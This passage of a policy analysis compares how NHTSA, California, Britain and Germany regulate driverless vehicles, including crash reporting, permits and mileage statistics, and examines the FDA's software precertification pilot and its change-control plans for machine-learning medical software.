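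NHTSA has enforced its 2021 order requiring companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. In October 2023, a car from Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports left out the dragging, and in September 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty and accept closer supervision. NHTSA said that by January 2025 it had received hundreds of reports under the 2021 order and had followed up on many of them.

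None of the voluntary programs had a comparable effect, but the order is less secure than a rule. NHTSA amended it in August 2021, April 2023 and June 2025. The 2025 version gave companies five days instead of one to report serious crashes, set a $1,000 damage threshold for reporting minor ones, and stopped requiring reports of Level 2 crashes whose only consequence was a tow. Each change makes it harder to compare reports from different periods. Brooks also criticized companies' freedom to redact their reports and warned that NHTSA could revoke the order at any time.

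The order also depends on a valid clearance number, because nobody has to answer a federal request for information that lacks one. In a 2026 notice, *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, NHTSA asked the White House budget office to extend the order's clearance. In a later notice with the same title, NHTSA asked to have it reinstated, which is what agencies request once a clearance has expired.

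A rule would fix most of this. Sidley's *The Department of Transportation's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026), a law firm's summary of the plans the department published that July, lists a proposed rule that would largely codify the reporting order. Performance standards for automated driving are much further off and have not reached the proposal stage. If NHTSA finishes the reporting rule, the order, which was compulsory from the start, will be the only one of its driverless-car measures from these years to become binding law.

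### Crashes without miles

NHTSA's crash-reporting order requires companies to report crashes but not how many miles their cars drive. In the first data NHTSA published, in June 2022, Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 crashes involving Level 2 driver-assistance systems reported over about ten months. This does not show that Tesla's system was more dangerous, because Tesla had far more such cars on the road than its competitors. Its cars also send crash data to the company automatically, while other manufacturers may learn of a crash only when a customer complains.

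The order does not require companies to disclose how many miles their cars drive, so its data alone cannot show which company's cars crash more often per mile, or whether driverless cars crash less often than human drivers. For example, a company that reported 60 crashes over 50 million miles would have 1.2 crashes per million miles, while a company that reported only 10 crashes over 2 million miles would have 5 per million.

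### How many miles would be enough?

Knowing the miles solves only part of the problem, because fatal crashes are so rare. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves. American drivers had caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the benchmark rate *F* is 0.0000000109 deaths per mile. Solving the last section's formula for the number of miles without a death, *n*, gives

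*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *F*) ≈ 3 / *F* ≈ 275 million miles

Driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock calculated that an 80% chance of showing that driverless cars had a death rate 20% below that of human drivers would require about 11 billion miles of driving, or about 500 years for a fleet of 100 cars running nonstop at 25 miles per hour. They concluded that test driving alone could not establish whether the cars were safer before companies put them into service.

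RAND's 2016 report *Driving to Safety* gives more encouraging figures for injuries than for deaths. Human drivers have about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a fleet needs to drive only about 3.9 million miles without one to show that it is no worse. A regulator could realistically judge driverless cars by injuries if it knew how many miles they had driven and if those miles were comparable to the miles people drive. Driverless taxis work in chosen cities and may avoid snow or fast roads, so comparing them with a national average can make them look safer or less safe than they are, depending on where they drive. Miles driven by an old version of the software also count only to the extent that the new version behaves the same way.

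Waymo's results now comfortably pass the injury threshold. In 2025, its researchers published a study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* covering 56.7 million miles driven with no one at the wheel. They compared the crashes Waymo had reported under NHTSA's order with the crash rates of human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. The study is Waymo's own, but the crash reports are public, and such a large gap is hard to explain by the choice of benchmark.

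By the end of September 2025, Waymo had not driven enough miles to show whether its cars are involved in fewer deaths than human drivers. They had covered about 127 million miles without a driver, a distance over which human drivers would cause about 1.4 deaths at RAND's rate. Two people had died in crashes involving Waymo's cars, both after another road user ran into stopped traffic. Counting both deaths, regardless of fault, gives a 95% range of roughly 0.2 to 5.7 deaths per 100 million miles, which includes rates about five times lower and five times higher than the human rate. The range will narrow as Waymo drives more miles. Waymo publishes its mileage by choice, and NHTSA's order does not require other operators to publish theirs.

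## Places that legislated for driverless vehicles

Rules that California adopted in April 2026 require companies to report how many miles their driverless cars cover, which NHTSA's crash-reporting order does not. The state can require this because, under a 2012 law, nobody may test or run a driverless car on its roads without a permit from its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Germany and Britain have since passed national laws that create their own permits. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in California, but in April 2026 no vehicle in Germany had a permit for regular driverless operation, and by early September no operator in Britain had used the new permit for driverless passenger services.

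### California

California neither banned nor regulated driverless cars when state senator Alex Padilla introduced SB 1298 in March 2012, and Google was already testing them there. Government Technology reported that one of the company's cars drove Padilla to the press conference. Google lobbied for the bill, and the Senate approved the final text 33 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1298* (2012). Automotive Fleet noted that Google's fleet had covered hundreds of thousands of miles by the time the governor signed the bill at the company's headquarters that September.

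SB 1298 allowed testing immediately, provided a licensed driver sat at the wheel. It also required the DMV to write rules for testing and public use by January 1, 2015. Cars had to store sensor data from at least 30 seconds before any collision, and manufacturers had to keep it for three years.

California's DMV met the deadline for its rules on testing with a driver. Under those 2014 rules, Autoblog (2014) reported, a company needed $5 million in insurance and paid $150 for a one-year permit covering 10 vehicles and 20 drivers. Companies also had to report crashes and file a yearly count of disengagements, which are times when a car left automated mode because the technology failed or the test driver had to take over. The harder rules, for testing without a driver and for public use, took effect in April 2018, more than three years late.

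Carrying passengers requires a second permit, from the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses limousine and ride-hailing companies. In 2018 the commission opened two pilots, one for cars with a safety driver and one for cars without. It barred companies from charging fares and required quarterly reports on trips and miles. In November 2020 it created permanent permits that allow fares, even for driverless cars. The first company to join the driverless pilot, Cruise, did so in June 2021, so that pilot cannot have informed the permanent rules for driverless service. The program became permanent because the commission wanted a lasting one and already had the authority to create it.

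In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission voted 3–1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. City officials had objected that stalled robotaxis were getting in the way of fire engines. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, and Cruise halved its fleet at the request of the California DMV. Another Cruise car later dragged a pedestrian in a crash. The DMV suspended the company's driverless permits 22 days after that crash, saying the cars were unsafe for the public and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. NHTSA had not issued a permit that it could suspend, and it announced its penalty for Cruise's incomplete crash reports 11 months after the DMV's suspension. Cruise never resumed driverless service, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

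Much of the 2026 rulebook matches the problems San Francisco had. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the department can now restrict a company's fleet size, area, speed or operating weather. In 2023 it had relied on Cruise agreeing to a request. Companies must answer emergency crews within 30 seconds and order their cars out of an area within two minutes of a message from local officials. Police can cite a company when its car breaks a traffic law. Companies must now report system failures, immobilized vehicles and hard braking, as well as miles driven.

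Public comment probably changed the text too. The DMV first proposed requiring a dedicated permit for both remote drivers and remote assistants, who help a car without driving it. The final version requires one only for remote drivers, as Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains. Covington (2026), another law firm, notes that the commission's separate requirements for robotaxis still apply.

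The 2026 rules also require a company to test a car or other light vehicle for 50,000 miles with a safety driver, then for another 50,000 without one, before it can apply to offer a commercial service. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without an injury rules out only rates above 3/50,000, or 6,000 injuries per 100 million miles, which is nearly 80 times the human rate of about 77. Testing over that distance can expose a car that fails often, but it can't show that a car is as safe as a human driver. A company must show that in the safety case the DMV now also requires, which is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use.

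### Britain

Companies could test self-driving vehicles in Britain without a new statute. A 2015 government code of practice confirmed that they could use any public road if a driver was ready to take over and the vehicle was roadworthy and insured. Removing the driver was harder, because traffic, taxi and bus laws were all written for vehicles with drivers. In 2018 the government asked the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, to design a new legal framework. After three consultations they published 75 recommendations in January 2022. A central recommendation was to make the company behind an approved self-driving system, not the person in the driver's seat, responsible for how the car drives.

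The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adopted most of this scheme. It requires safety principles under which authorized vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It also covers authorization, supervision in use, incident investigation and passenger services. These provisions came mainly from legal analysis and consultation, and drew little on test drive results.

Parliament set no deadline for the Act to take effect and left the timing to ministers. They first aimed for 2026, then for the second half of 2027. In June 2025 they decided to bring commercial pilots forward by a year, to spring 2026. According to Jones Day (2026), this meant starting Part 5, on passenger permits, before the rest of the Act. The firm expects the rest to come fully into force from late 2027.

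The Part 5 permit covers services that resemble taxis, private hire cars or buses, so operators do not have to fit driverless cars into licensing laws written for drivers. The Department for Transport consulted on the details, received 169 responses and laid the regulations before Parliament in April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Permits can last up to five years, but the first pilot permits will run for about 12 to 18 months. The vehicle also needs a special order and registration as self-driving under a 2018 act, according to the law firm Shoosmiths, and a taxi-like service needs the consent of the local licensing authority. Permit holders must publish reports on their service, including how they meet the needs of older and disabled passengers.

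London's first robotaxi service, which Uber and the British company Wayve launched in September 2026, operates outside the driverless permit scheme. Transport for London licensed the cars as private hire vehicles (Ingham, 2026, *TfL licenses robotaxis for supervised Uber trips in London*), a license that requires a human driver. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, found that the driverless permit was still unused. A pilot permit issued at the end of 2026 would expire between the end of 2027 and mid-2028, so ministers will have to settle most of the full regime before they have the first pilots' full results, unless they delay it again.

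### Germany

Germany legislated earlier than Britain, but its law has achieved the least of those covered here. The 2017 act covers Level 3 automation, in which the car drives itself in some conditions and the driver may look away but must take over when the system signals. The act allowed such a system only if it was described in international technical rules in force in Germany or had an exemption under European Union (EU) law. No such rules existed until January 2021, when a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping took effect, at first for speeds up to 60 km/h on motorways.

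The 2017 act also required the government to evaluate it, the kind of review that scholars of experimental rules recommend. The Bundesregierung's *Bericht über die Ergebnisse der Evaluation der Regelungen zum automatisierten Fahren* (2021) found that Germany had not approved any automated vehicles and that, as far as the government knew, nobody had applied. This left the government with no approved vehicles to evaluate.

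A second act, in 2021, covers Level 4 vehicles, which need no driver within defined conditions. Trials were already possible, and the parliamentary committee handling the bill wanted to move beyond them to regular operation. A company needs an operating permit for the vehicle from the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) and a state authority's approval of the area where it will run. A human "technical supervisor" must be able to shut the vehicle down from outside. The owner must store data such as the vehicle's position, speed, software status and any intervention by the supervisor, and give it to the KBA on request. For development work, the KBA can issue a testing permit instead.

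The Bundestag's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, in *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), obtained the KBA's figures as of April 27, 2026:

| Type of permit | Number |
|---|---|
| Level 4 operating permits | 0 |
| Level 3 system approvals | 2 (Mercedes-Benz and BMW) |
| Vehicles approved for testing Level 3 or 4 | about 250 |

Even the two Level 3 approvals have had little lasting effect. The systems cost buyers around €6,000 extra, and in early 2026 both companies announced they would drop them from their new models, citing high costs and weak demand. Testing continues, and in mid-2026 the KBA gave the Chinese company Momenta a nationwide Level 4 testing permit, according to AEE Mobility's *Momenta Receives Nationwide L4 Testing Approval from the German KBA*.

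The studies and companies that the research service surveyed mostly blamed a lack of common international rules, which keeps manufacturers from selling the same car in other countries. EU law lets a manufacturer register only 1,500 driverless vehicles of each type a year. In 2022 the European Commission said it would develop rules for larger numbers by July 2024, but the limit was still in place in May 2026. The industry association Bitkom also complains, in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), that authorities check the same safety evidence twice, once for the vehicle and again for its operating area.

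German officials and industry groups simulated the approval of an operating area but had to leave out the real drive because they had no vehicle, according to *Simulationsprojekt Überprüfung einer Realfahrt im Rahmen der Betriebsbereichsgenehmigung* (2026), a letter in the Bundestag's lobbying register.

Trials have so far led to more requests for legal changes than actual changes. Public transport companies learned from their pilots that a minor software update might trigger a new assessment of the whole system, and they want an exception for updates that do not affect safety. A government bill of January 2026 aligns the law's terminology with international usage. The government said in *Modellregionen autonomes und vernetztes Fahren* (Bundesregierung, 2026) that it wanted to move faster from pilots to regular operation, but it could not yet say when or where its planned model regions would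 open.

### Does authority explain the difference?

In all three places, companies were testing cars before the legislature acted, but the DMV, the KBA and the British transport department each had statutory authority for its permits from the day it issued or offered them. None of them therefore had to turn a voluntary scheme into a compulsory one, a step NHTSA did not take with its safety assessments.

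NHTSA could also have made binding rules, but the DMV had an order from its legislature to write them. The deadline alone was a weak tool, since the department missed it by three years, but it still had to write the rules after the deadline passed. NHTSA could reject the recommendation to make self-assessments compulsory, and no statute required it to revisit the question.

A plausible rival explanation for Britain and Germany is that their governments can pass their own bills. The German government's draft of the 2021 act was before the Bundestag in March, and the committee reported on it in May. The British bill took about six months, and ministers could then make the passenger regulations by a procedure that requires no vote in favor (UK Parliament, *Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations 2026*, 2026). This explanation fits California less well, where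 an individual senator introduced the bill and nobody in the Senate voted against it. The US House of Representatives also passed its 2017 bill without a recorded vote, but the bill died in the dispute over preemption. SB 1298 raised no such dispute because California already controlled who could drive on its roads.

Company demand may matter more. Google wanted legal certainty, and the German government justified its 2017 act partly as a way to provide that certainty to the car industry. US manufacturers needed no federal permission to sell a driverless car that met existing standards, so they had nothing to gain from a federal reporting duty alone. Sponsors in Congress had to add exemptions and preemption to win their support. But the German permits show that companies don't necessarily use a law they wanted.

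In all three places, legislation passed, industry was interested and officials had power, so comparing them cannot separate the causes. NHTSA and the California DMV make a better comparison because they dealt with many of the same companies in the same years. By late 2019, far more companies held California testing permits, which required them to report, than had published a self-assessment for NHTSA. Both agencies had legal power, but the DMV also issued permits that the companies needed, and it could revoke them.

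## The FDA software precertification pilot, 2017 to 2022

Like California's DMV with driverless cars, the FDA can keep many medical devices off the market until their makers show that they are safe. In its software precertification pilot, usually called Pre-Cert, the agency tried to use that power more lightly on companies it trusted. When the pilot ended in September 2022 without a new law, software makers lost the prospect of a faster route to market. The ordinary reviews stayed in force, so patients lost no protection.

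### A law of 1976 and software that changes every month

Congress set up the current system for regulating medical devices in 1976, with three classes based on the controls needed to give a "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness. Class I devices, such as bandages, need only general controls. Class II devices usually also need special controls, which are requirements, such as a performance test, that the FDA writes for a specific type of device. Class III devices, such as pacemakers, generally need the agency's approval before sale.

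Most class II devices that need a review reach the market through a 510(k) submission, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A new type of device has nothing to be equivalent to, so the law puts it in class III automatically, even if the risk is low. Its maker can file a De Novo request asking the FDA to move it to class I or II. If the agency agrees, it creates a new device type, and makers of similar products can then submit a 510(k).

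The maker of a 510(k) device has to file again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This rule suits products that rarely change. In its working model for the new program, *Software Precertification Program* (2019), the FDA observed that hardware makers modify a device every few months to years, while software developers modify theirs every few weeks to months. A developer that finds a fault through user feedback could have a fix ready long before a review was finished. The agency also doubted that reviewers could judge a program from its code alone, partly because software often affects patients indirectly, as when a doctor relies on a program that misreads a scan.

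The pilot covered software as a medical device (SaMD), meaning software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a physical medical device. A phone app that checks skin photos for signs of disease would qualify, but the software inside a pacemaker would not.

### Judging the company before the product

FDA's *Fostering Medical Innovation* (2017), the notice that launched the pilot that July, proposed to assess a company's way of working once and rely on the result when its products came up for review. By January 2019 the working model had four parts:

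1. **Appraisal.** FDA staff would examine whether a company had a "culture of quality and organizational excellence", judged by five principles: product quality, patient safety, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity responsibility and a proactive culture.
2. **Review determination.** The risk of each product and the result of the company's appraisal would decide whether the product needed a review before sale.
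3. **Streamlined review.** If it did, the FDA would look only at what was specific to that product, because it had already examined the company's general procedures.
4. **Real-world performance.** The company would keep sending data on itself and its products after launch, and recurring safety problems could trigger a new appraisal.

A precertified company might sell a low-risk app without any review. For a higher-risk app, it would submit evidence that the app worked on patients but would not have to explain again how its engineers test code.

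The proposal assumed that companies that apply good development processes consistently produce safe and effective software, a premise the FDA stated in an appendix to its final report. This is plausible, but a well-run company can still build an app on a medical idea that turns out to be wrong. The working model also let each company choose which business units to submit and show excellence by its own measures. That made the appraisal adaptable to large and small firms, but it also made firms harder to compare and let a company submit its best unit.

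The 2017 notice invited up to nine companies with a record of developing, testing and maintaining software well. They had to share their performance measures, collect data on products in use, and accept site visits. MedTech Dive reported that the nine the FDA chose that September included Apple, Fitbit and Johnson & Johnson.

The FDA chose the nine pilot companies for their good records. That was a sensible way to learn what good practice looks like, but it made the pilot a poor test of whether the appraisal could tell a careful developer from a careless one. The FDA had reason to think all nine were careful, so an appraisal that passed every company would have looked just as accurate.

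### Did the FDA have the authority?

In the 2017 notice, the FDA described the pilot as one of its efforts to develop new approaches "within its existing authorities", even though it hoped the resulting program would let some products skip review. In October 2018, three Democrats on the Senate health committee, Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith, wrote to the agency with questions and concerns about the pilot. Some critics were calling the proposal extralegal. *FDA falls back to de novo path for software pre-cert* (McCarty, 2019) reports that the agency added elements of the De Novo process to address that criticism.

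In a short framework document that accompanied the January 2019 working model, the FDA argued that a company did not have to supply all the information required in a De Novo request at once. The FDA would keep the records of its appraisal of the company on file. The company would later submit only the missing information and certify that it still followed the procedures the agency had examined. Together, these would give the FDA everything the law requires. If it granted the request, it could write parts of the appraisal, or a duty to collect data after launch, into the special controls for the new device type. Those controls could let a company make some updates without a new submission.

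This argument was reasonable, but it justified only a shorter submission. The FDA acknowledged in the test plan it published alongside the framework that it would need additional legislative authority to let precertified companies put lower-risk products straight on the market.

In June 2019, the FDA similarly told the senators that the De Novo process gave it authority to run the pilot, but that it might need Congress's help to implement the program fully. A spokesperson told MedTech Dive that if the approach proved effective, it "would require new legislation to implement".

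On October 30, 2019, Senators Warren, Murray, and Smith sent a second letter, with 18 detailed questions by MedTech Dive's count. They asked whether the FDA believed that Congress had meant the De Novo pathway for pilots that fundamentally change how the agency reviews devices, and why the agency treated the companies' performance measures as confidential. In a statement released with the letter, they said they were still concerned about whether current law allowed the pilot (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Senators Warren, Murray, and Smith Raise Further Questions About the FDA's Oversight*, 2019).

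The senators worried mainly that precertification would weaken safety review, but some in the industry shared their doubts about the FDA's authority. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade association, had told the FDA in March that settling the question of authority was critical. Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer who represents device companies, said he approached the issue differently from the senators but shared many of their concerns.

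The pilot also left a gap in enforcement. Ben Zegarelli, a lawyer at Mintz Levin, pointed out that the FDA bases recalls and warning letters on a product's clearance and has no equivalent for a company's processes. If a precertified company let its standards slip, it was unclear what the agency could do about products it had already cleared quickly.

The FDA chose to wait before asking Congress for new powers. Marisa Cruz, its senior medical adviser for digital affairs, said in 2019 that it first needed "a clear outcome for the test plan." Bakul Patel, its director for digital health, said that changes are hard to get through Congress, so the agency wanted to ask for the right ones the first time. Waiting was prudent, but it meant the FDA had to produce convincing evidence for a new law while working under the limits of existing law.

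### Testing the new review beside the old one

In its test plan, the FDA proposed two ways to check whether an appraisal and a streamlined review together would give it as sound a basis for judging a product as its traditional review.

In the first test, staff went back to submissions the FDA had already reviewed. They pulled out the product-specific parts that a streamlined review would include, then asked what else a reviewer would need to reach a decision and whether an appraisal of the company would have supplied it. Nobody had appraised the companies when they made those submissions, so the team wrote a mock appraisal summary from its site visits and public comments. In a mid-2019 progress update, the FDA reported that reviewers had generally been able to decide and that the test showed the approach was feasible.

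But the reviewers had worked from an invented summary, so they could show only that a summary of this kind would contain enough information, not that a real appraisal would be accurate. In 2020 the FDA planned further tests using submissions it had already authorized. Such tests can show whether the new review would wrongly reject a good product, but not whether it would make the more dangerous mistake of letting a bad one through.

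The second set of tests was better designed. A company filed an ordinary De Novo request or 510(k) submission for permission to sell a product. FDA staff assembled a mock streamlined package from the company's appraisal and parts of that application, and hid the rest. A separate team tried to reach a decision from the package and could ask for specific hidden documents if it found gaps. The agency then made its official decision on the full application in the usual way. This allowed the two decisions to be compared for each product, with no risk to patients because the mock review never determined whether a product could be sold.

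The weakness was in how the FDA would judge the results. The test plan gave no number of products to test and no rate of disagreement that would count against the new review. The agency would consider its model "confirmed" once the framework stopped changing over several submissions, but staff could stop revising a flawed model. The plan also stated that by the end the FDA "will have demonstrated" that the new process met its legal requirements, and it did not describe what would count as failure.

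A stricter plan would have needed many more products. If the two reviews agreed on every product, the formula for trials without a failure gives

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) ≈ 58.4

so the FDA would have needed 59 agreements in a row to show, at 95% confidence, that the two reviews disagree less than 5% of the time. Even then, it would have shown only that the new review matches the old one, whose decisions are not always right.

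The comparison is also complicated because reviewers could ask for hidden documents. If they asked for enough, the streamlined review would become the traditional one and the two would be bound to agree. The useful measure was therefore how much reviewers asked to see. FDA's *Developing the Software Precertification Program* (2020) reported discouraging results. Reviewers varied in which hidden information they needed to reach a comparable outcome, and the agency was still looking for the reason.

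### Why the tests yielded so little

The FDA ended the pilot with a report listing the obstacles the agency had met. The law firm Nelson Mullins dates the report to September 26, 2022, in *FDA Concludes Software Pre-Cert Pilot Program, Noting Federal Legislative Action is Needed*.

The first was the limit of nine companies, which kept the pilot below the Paperwork Reduction Act's threshold of ten. The FDA could therefore question participants without new approval from the White House budget office.

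The FDA could have sought approval for a larger pilot under the act, as NHTSA did for its driverless-car self-assessments, which were open to every developer. But an agency seeking approval has to describe what it will ask, and in 2017 the FDA had not settled what an appraisal should cover. Staying under ten participants probably let it change its questions as it learned, but the sample was too small to show much about the industry.

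The agency found a partial way around the limit. In May 2019 it invited other companies to volunteer products for testing (Lenz 2019, *FDA's Pre-Cert Program Enters its Testing Phase*). Thompson told Health Data Management that this had not been the plan as recently as January. The FDA may have been able to include these companies because they were already preparing applications, for which it had standing paperwork approval. Volunteering did not give them a faster route to market. The FDA explained in its frequently asked questions, *Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program*, that it was not certifying companies or authorizing products through the pilot.

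The second obstacle was the De Novo pathway. The FDA had adopted it to put the pilot on firmer legal ground, but De Novo requests are only for new types of device. Software that resembles a product already on sale goes through the 510(k) route, so few of the companies' products could be used in a formal trial. The agency could still run mock reviews on 510(k) submissions, as the test plan intended, but it could not use precertification to clear them until a De Novo decision had created a suitable device type.

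The third obstacle also came from the pathway, because special controls apply to a type of device, whoever makes it. If the FDA had cleared a participant's new app for detecting sleep apnea on condition that the developer report certain performance data, a competitor with an equivalent app would have had to meet the same condition, even if it had not joined the pilot. The agency hoped to let companies outside the pilot satisfy the controls in other ways, such as by sending data with their own submissions, but they would still have faced a requirement that came from an experiment. The FDA never put any such controls in place, and said that the test submissions would not create them.

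The FDA clearly had the power to write special controls, but it had no legal way to confine them to the companies in the experiment. In the stock-fee case, by contrast, the SEC had no power to impose its experiment on the exchanges.

The fourth obstacle was that the FDA could not require participants to give it information beyond what the law already required. The companies volunteered a good deal, but in different forms, and the agency struggled to develop a repeatable method from it. More legal power might have helped by letting the FDA insist on a common format, but the agency could have asked volunteers to agree to one as a condition of joining, just as it asked them to accept site visits.

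The FDA created the last obstacle itself. It ran the first appraisals without pre-specified criteria, to avoid constraining the design too early, and used them mainly to work out what the criteria should be. The results were not specific enough for reviewers to make decisions. Exploring first is reasonable if a second stage then tests the criteria that emerge. In 2020, three years into the pilot, the FDA was still modeling what its thresholds for excellence might be. It had planned to identify the new legal powers it needed and then test the program on a larger scale, but it closed the pilot without a larger test.

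### What the FDA learned

The FDA learned more about how to inspect a software company than about whether inspections make products safer. Its appraisals took three to four days and were done by a team that included at least a software expert, a clinician, a premarket reviewer, a compliance expert and a specialist in business operations. In-person visits went deeper, but the agency found remote sessions and data reviews useful too when the pandemic moved the work online. It also learned more from tracking a company's performance measures over time than from reading its written procedures. Some companies could show only that they followed their procedures, while more mature ones could point to product changes they had made because of the data.

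From the appraisals, a public workshop, comments and published research, the FDA collected 250 performance indicators and metrics. It sorted the commonly used ones into nine categories:

- complaints
- data quality
- defects
- device activations and user adherence, or whether people keep using the product
- regression testing, which checks that a change has not broken something that used to work
- releases
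- rollbacks, in which a developer withdraws an update and restores an earlier version
- services
- security

Companies in the pilot already used many of these measures, so a future program could collect them without inventing new ones. But they mostly describe how well software runs and how quickly its developer fixes it. An app can have few defects, rare rollbacks and loyal users and still give bad medical advice. In its 2020 update, the FDA said it had found measures of health benefit harder to identify.

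The reviews of past submissions also exposed a problem with the proposed shortcut. A reviewer could use either a brief statement that the company was precertified, taken on trust, or a detailed report of the appraisal to study alongside the product. A mid-length summary was the worst option because it raised more questions than it answered. Lenz (2022), in *FDA's Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?*, noted that companies would welcome the brief statement, but that writing the detailed report could be as much work as the documents it replaced. For the shortcut to save much time, the FDA would therefore have had to accept the appraisal without reviewing it again.

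The FDA was not ready to rely on company appraisals alone because it found that they could not replace clinical and cybersecurity reviews for all moderate-risk devices. A company's testing habits may carry over from one product to the next, but evidence that one app correctly identifies a disease does not show whether another one does. Each product also has its own security weaknesses. Even for low-risk devices, the FDA thought it needed to do more work before it could identify which were safe to sell based on an appraisal alone.

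This still allowed for a more modest program. The FDA suggested that a thorough appraisal could reduce the number of individual reviews and focus the remaining ones on clinical performance, cybersecurity and other product-specific matters, which was close to the streamlined review in the working model. The finding counted against the more ambitious part of the proposal, which would have let precertified companies skip review for some products.

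### Legal limits or weak design?

In 2022 the FDA attributed the pilot's outcome mainly to current law. It thought new legislation was necessary, and that this could add to the existing pathways without replacing them. Both Lenz and Al-Faruque (2022), in *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*, pointed out that the agency did not describe the legislation in any detail. Thompson told Al-Faruque that the agency should have known from the start that its authority was too narrow, and blamed the industry for encouraging it.

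Thompson was largely right that the obstacle was foreseeable. The FDA had written in January 2019 that it would need new powers to let products skip review, and the pilot could not have given it those powers, whatever its results. These legal limits are enough to explain why the pilot did not lead directly to a permanent program.

Legal limits are less convincing as an explanation of why the FDA learned so little in five years. The agency did not need a new statute to state in advance what an appraisal should measure or how often the two reviews would have to agree. It could have included rejected applications in its tests on past submissions, since those tests used records it already held and needed no volunteers. The law also did not require it to recruit only companies with good track records. A careless developer might not have volunteered, but the FDA could have asked the companies it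 recruited for a mixture of stronger and weaker business units.

If Congress had granted the FDA every power it wanted in 2017, the agency could have enrolled more companies, required data in one format and applied special controls only to participants. But it would still have begun without criteria, and it would still have found that appraising a company cannot show whether a particular product works on patients. With a well-designed pilot under existing law, the FDA could not have launched the full program, but it could have told Congress how often streamlined reviews matched full ones, how much time they saved and for which kinds of product they failed, which would have given legislators something specific to write into a bill.

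The two causes also reinforced each other. The De Novo route reduced the number of products and the nine-company limit reduced the number of participants, so even a well-designed test would have struggled to reach 59 matching reviews. The lack of results then left the FDA with little evidence to support a request for the powers that would have produced more. In 2019 the FDA decided to wait for a clear outcome before going to Congress, which made sense only if the pilot could produce one.

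Turnover seems less important here, at least as a direct cause. The pilot began under Commissioner Scott Gottlieb and ran for another three years after he left in 2019. Companies' incentives may have mattered more. Participants had a say in designing a future program, but the pilot never gave them faster reviews, and no product depended on its survival. By Wallsten's reasoning about policy experiments, that made the pilot easy to end. Newer firms had another reason for caution, because established companies have more data to show an appraiser.

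Thompson also thought the FDA had overlooked a narrower option. In a 2019 paper on medical AI, the agency had suggested that a company could describe in advance how its algorithm would change and how it would test each change, so that updates within those limits would not need separate reviews. Thompson told Al-Faruque that the FDA could do much of this under the existing statute and had already cleared some products on that basis.

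## Medical software policies that reached statute

In December 2022, three months after the FDA closed its precertification pilot, Congress wrote two of the agency's other software policies into the device law. One lets companies get future product updates approved in advance. The other requires companies that sell internet-connected devices to plan for security flaws.

### Approving the change in advance

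The requirement to file again before a significant change suits machine-learning software poorly, because developers improve it by retraining it on new data. Most of the machine-learning products the FDA had authorized by 2019 were therefore "locked", meaning the same input always gave the same output until the maker released a new version.

That April the FDA proposed a way around the problem in its *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*. A company would describe its planned changes and tests in a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA would review together with the product. The company would not file again for changes within the plan, but it would keep records, update the labeling and tell users.

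The paper drew on precertification and assumed that developers would follow its principles of organizational excellence, but the plan did not depend on precertification. *FDA's AI White Paper* (2019), from the law firm Akin Gump, suggested that the change protocol might serve as an alternative to the pilot. A plan covers one product, so the FDA does not have to decide whether the whole company is trustworthy, and the plan puts no conditions on competitors.

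### A worked example

One hypothetical product in the FDA's paper reads chest X-rays of hospital patients who have a new feeding tube. If a tube seems to be in the wrong place, the software moves the X-ray up the radiologist's queue. The maker's plan allows two changes. The maker may retrain the algorithm on real-world data to improve accuracy. Once the algorithm reaches a set performance threshold, the software may also alert nurses directly in its highest-confidence cases.

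The FDA did not set a number for the threshold. Suppose the plan requires the maker to show, at 95% confidence, that the algorithm finds more than 90% of misplaced tubes, using 200 X-rays of misplaced tubes that it has never processed before. An algorithm with a true detection rate of 90% would miss 20 on average, and would miss 12 or fewer only about 3% of the time. A retrained version that finds at least 188 therefore passes. One that finds 184, or 92%, fails, because an algorithm with a true rate of 90% would do at least that well about one time in five.

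The plan also needs a limit on false alarms, since software that flagged every X-ray would find every misplaced tube. It must keep the maker from retesting until a version passes. If the maker tested 20 retrained versions that each find exactly 90% of misplaced tubes, using new X-rays every time, there would be a nearly even chance that at least one would pass. The FDA's outline of a protocol addresses this by covering how often the maker may retrain and test, and how it keeps information about the test images out of development.

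A version that passes can go to hospitals without further review. If the maker instead trained an algorithm to find pneumonia on the same X-rays, the plan would not cover it, even if the methods were similar. Detecting pneumonia is a different clinical task and needs a new set of expert-labeled images for testing, so the FDA might require a new submission.

### From a discussion paper to section 515C

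The FDA warned in 2019 that its approach "may require additional statutory authority to implement fully". It had received more than a hundred comments by June. According to JD Supra (2019), support varied, and commenters largely wanted the agency to work with groups already writing industry standards and to clarify its expectations.

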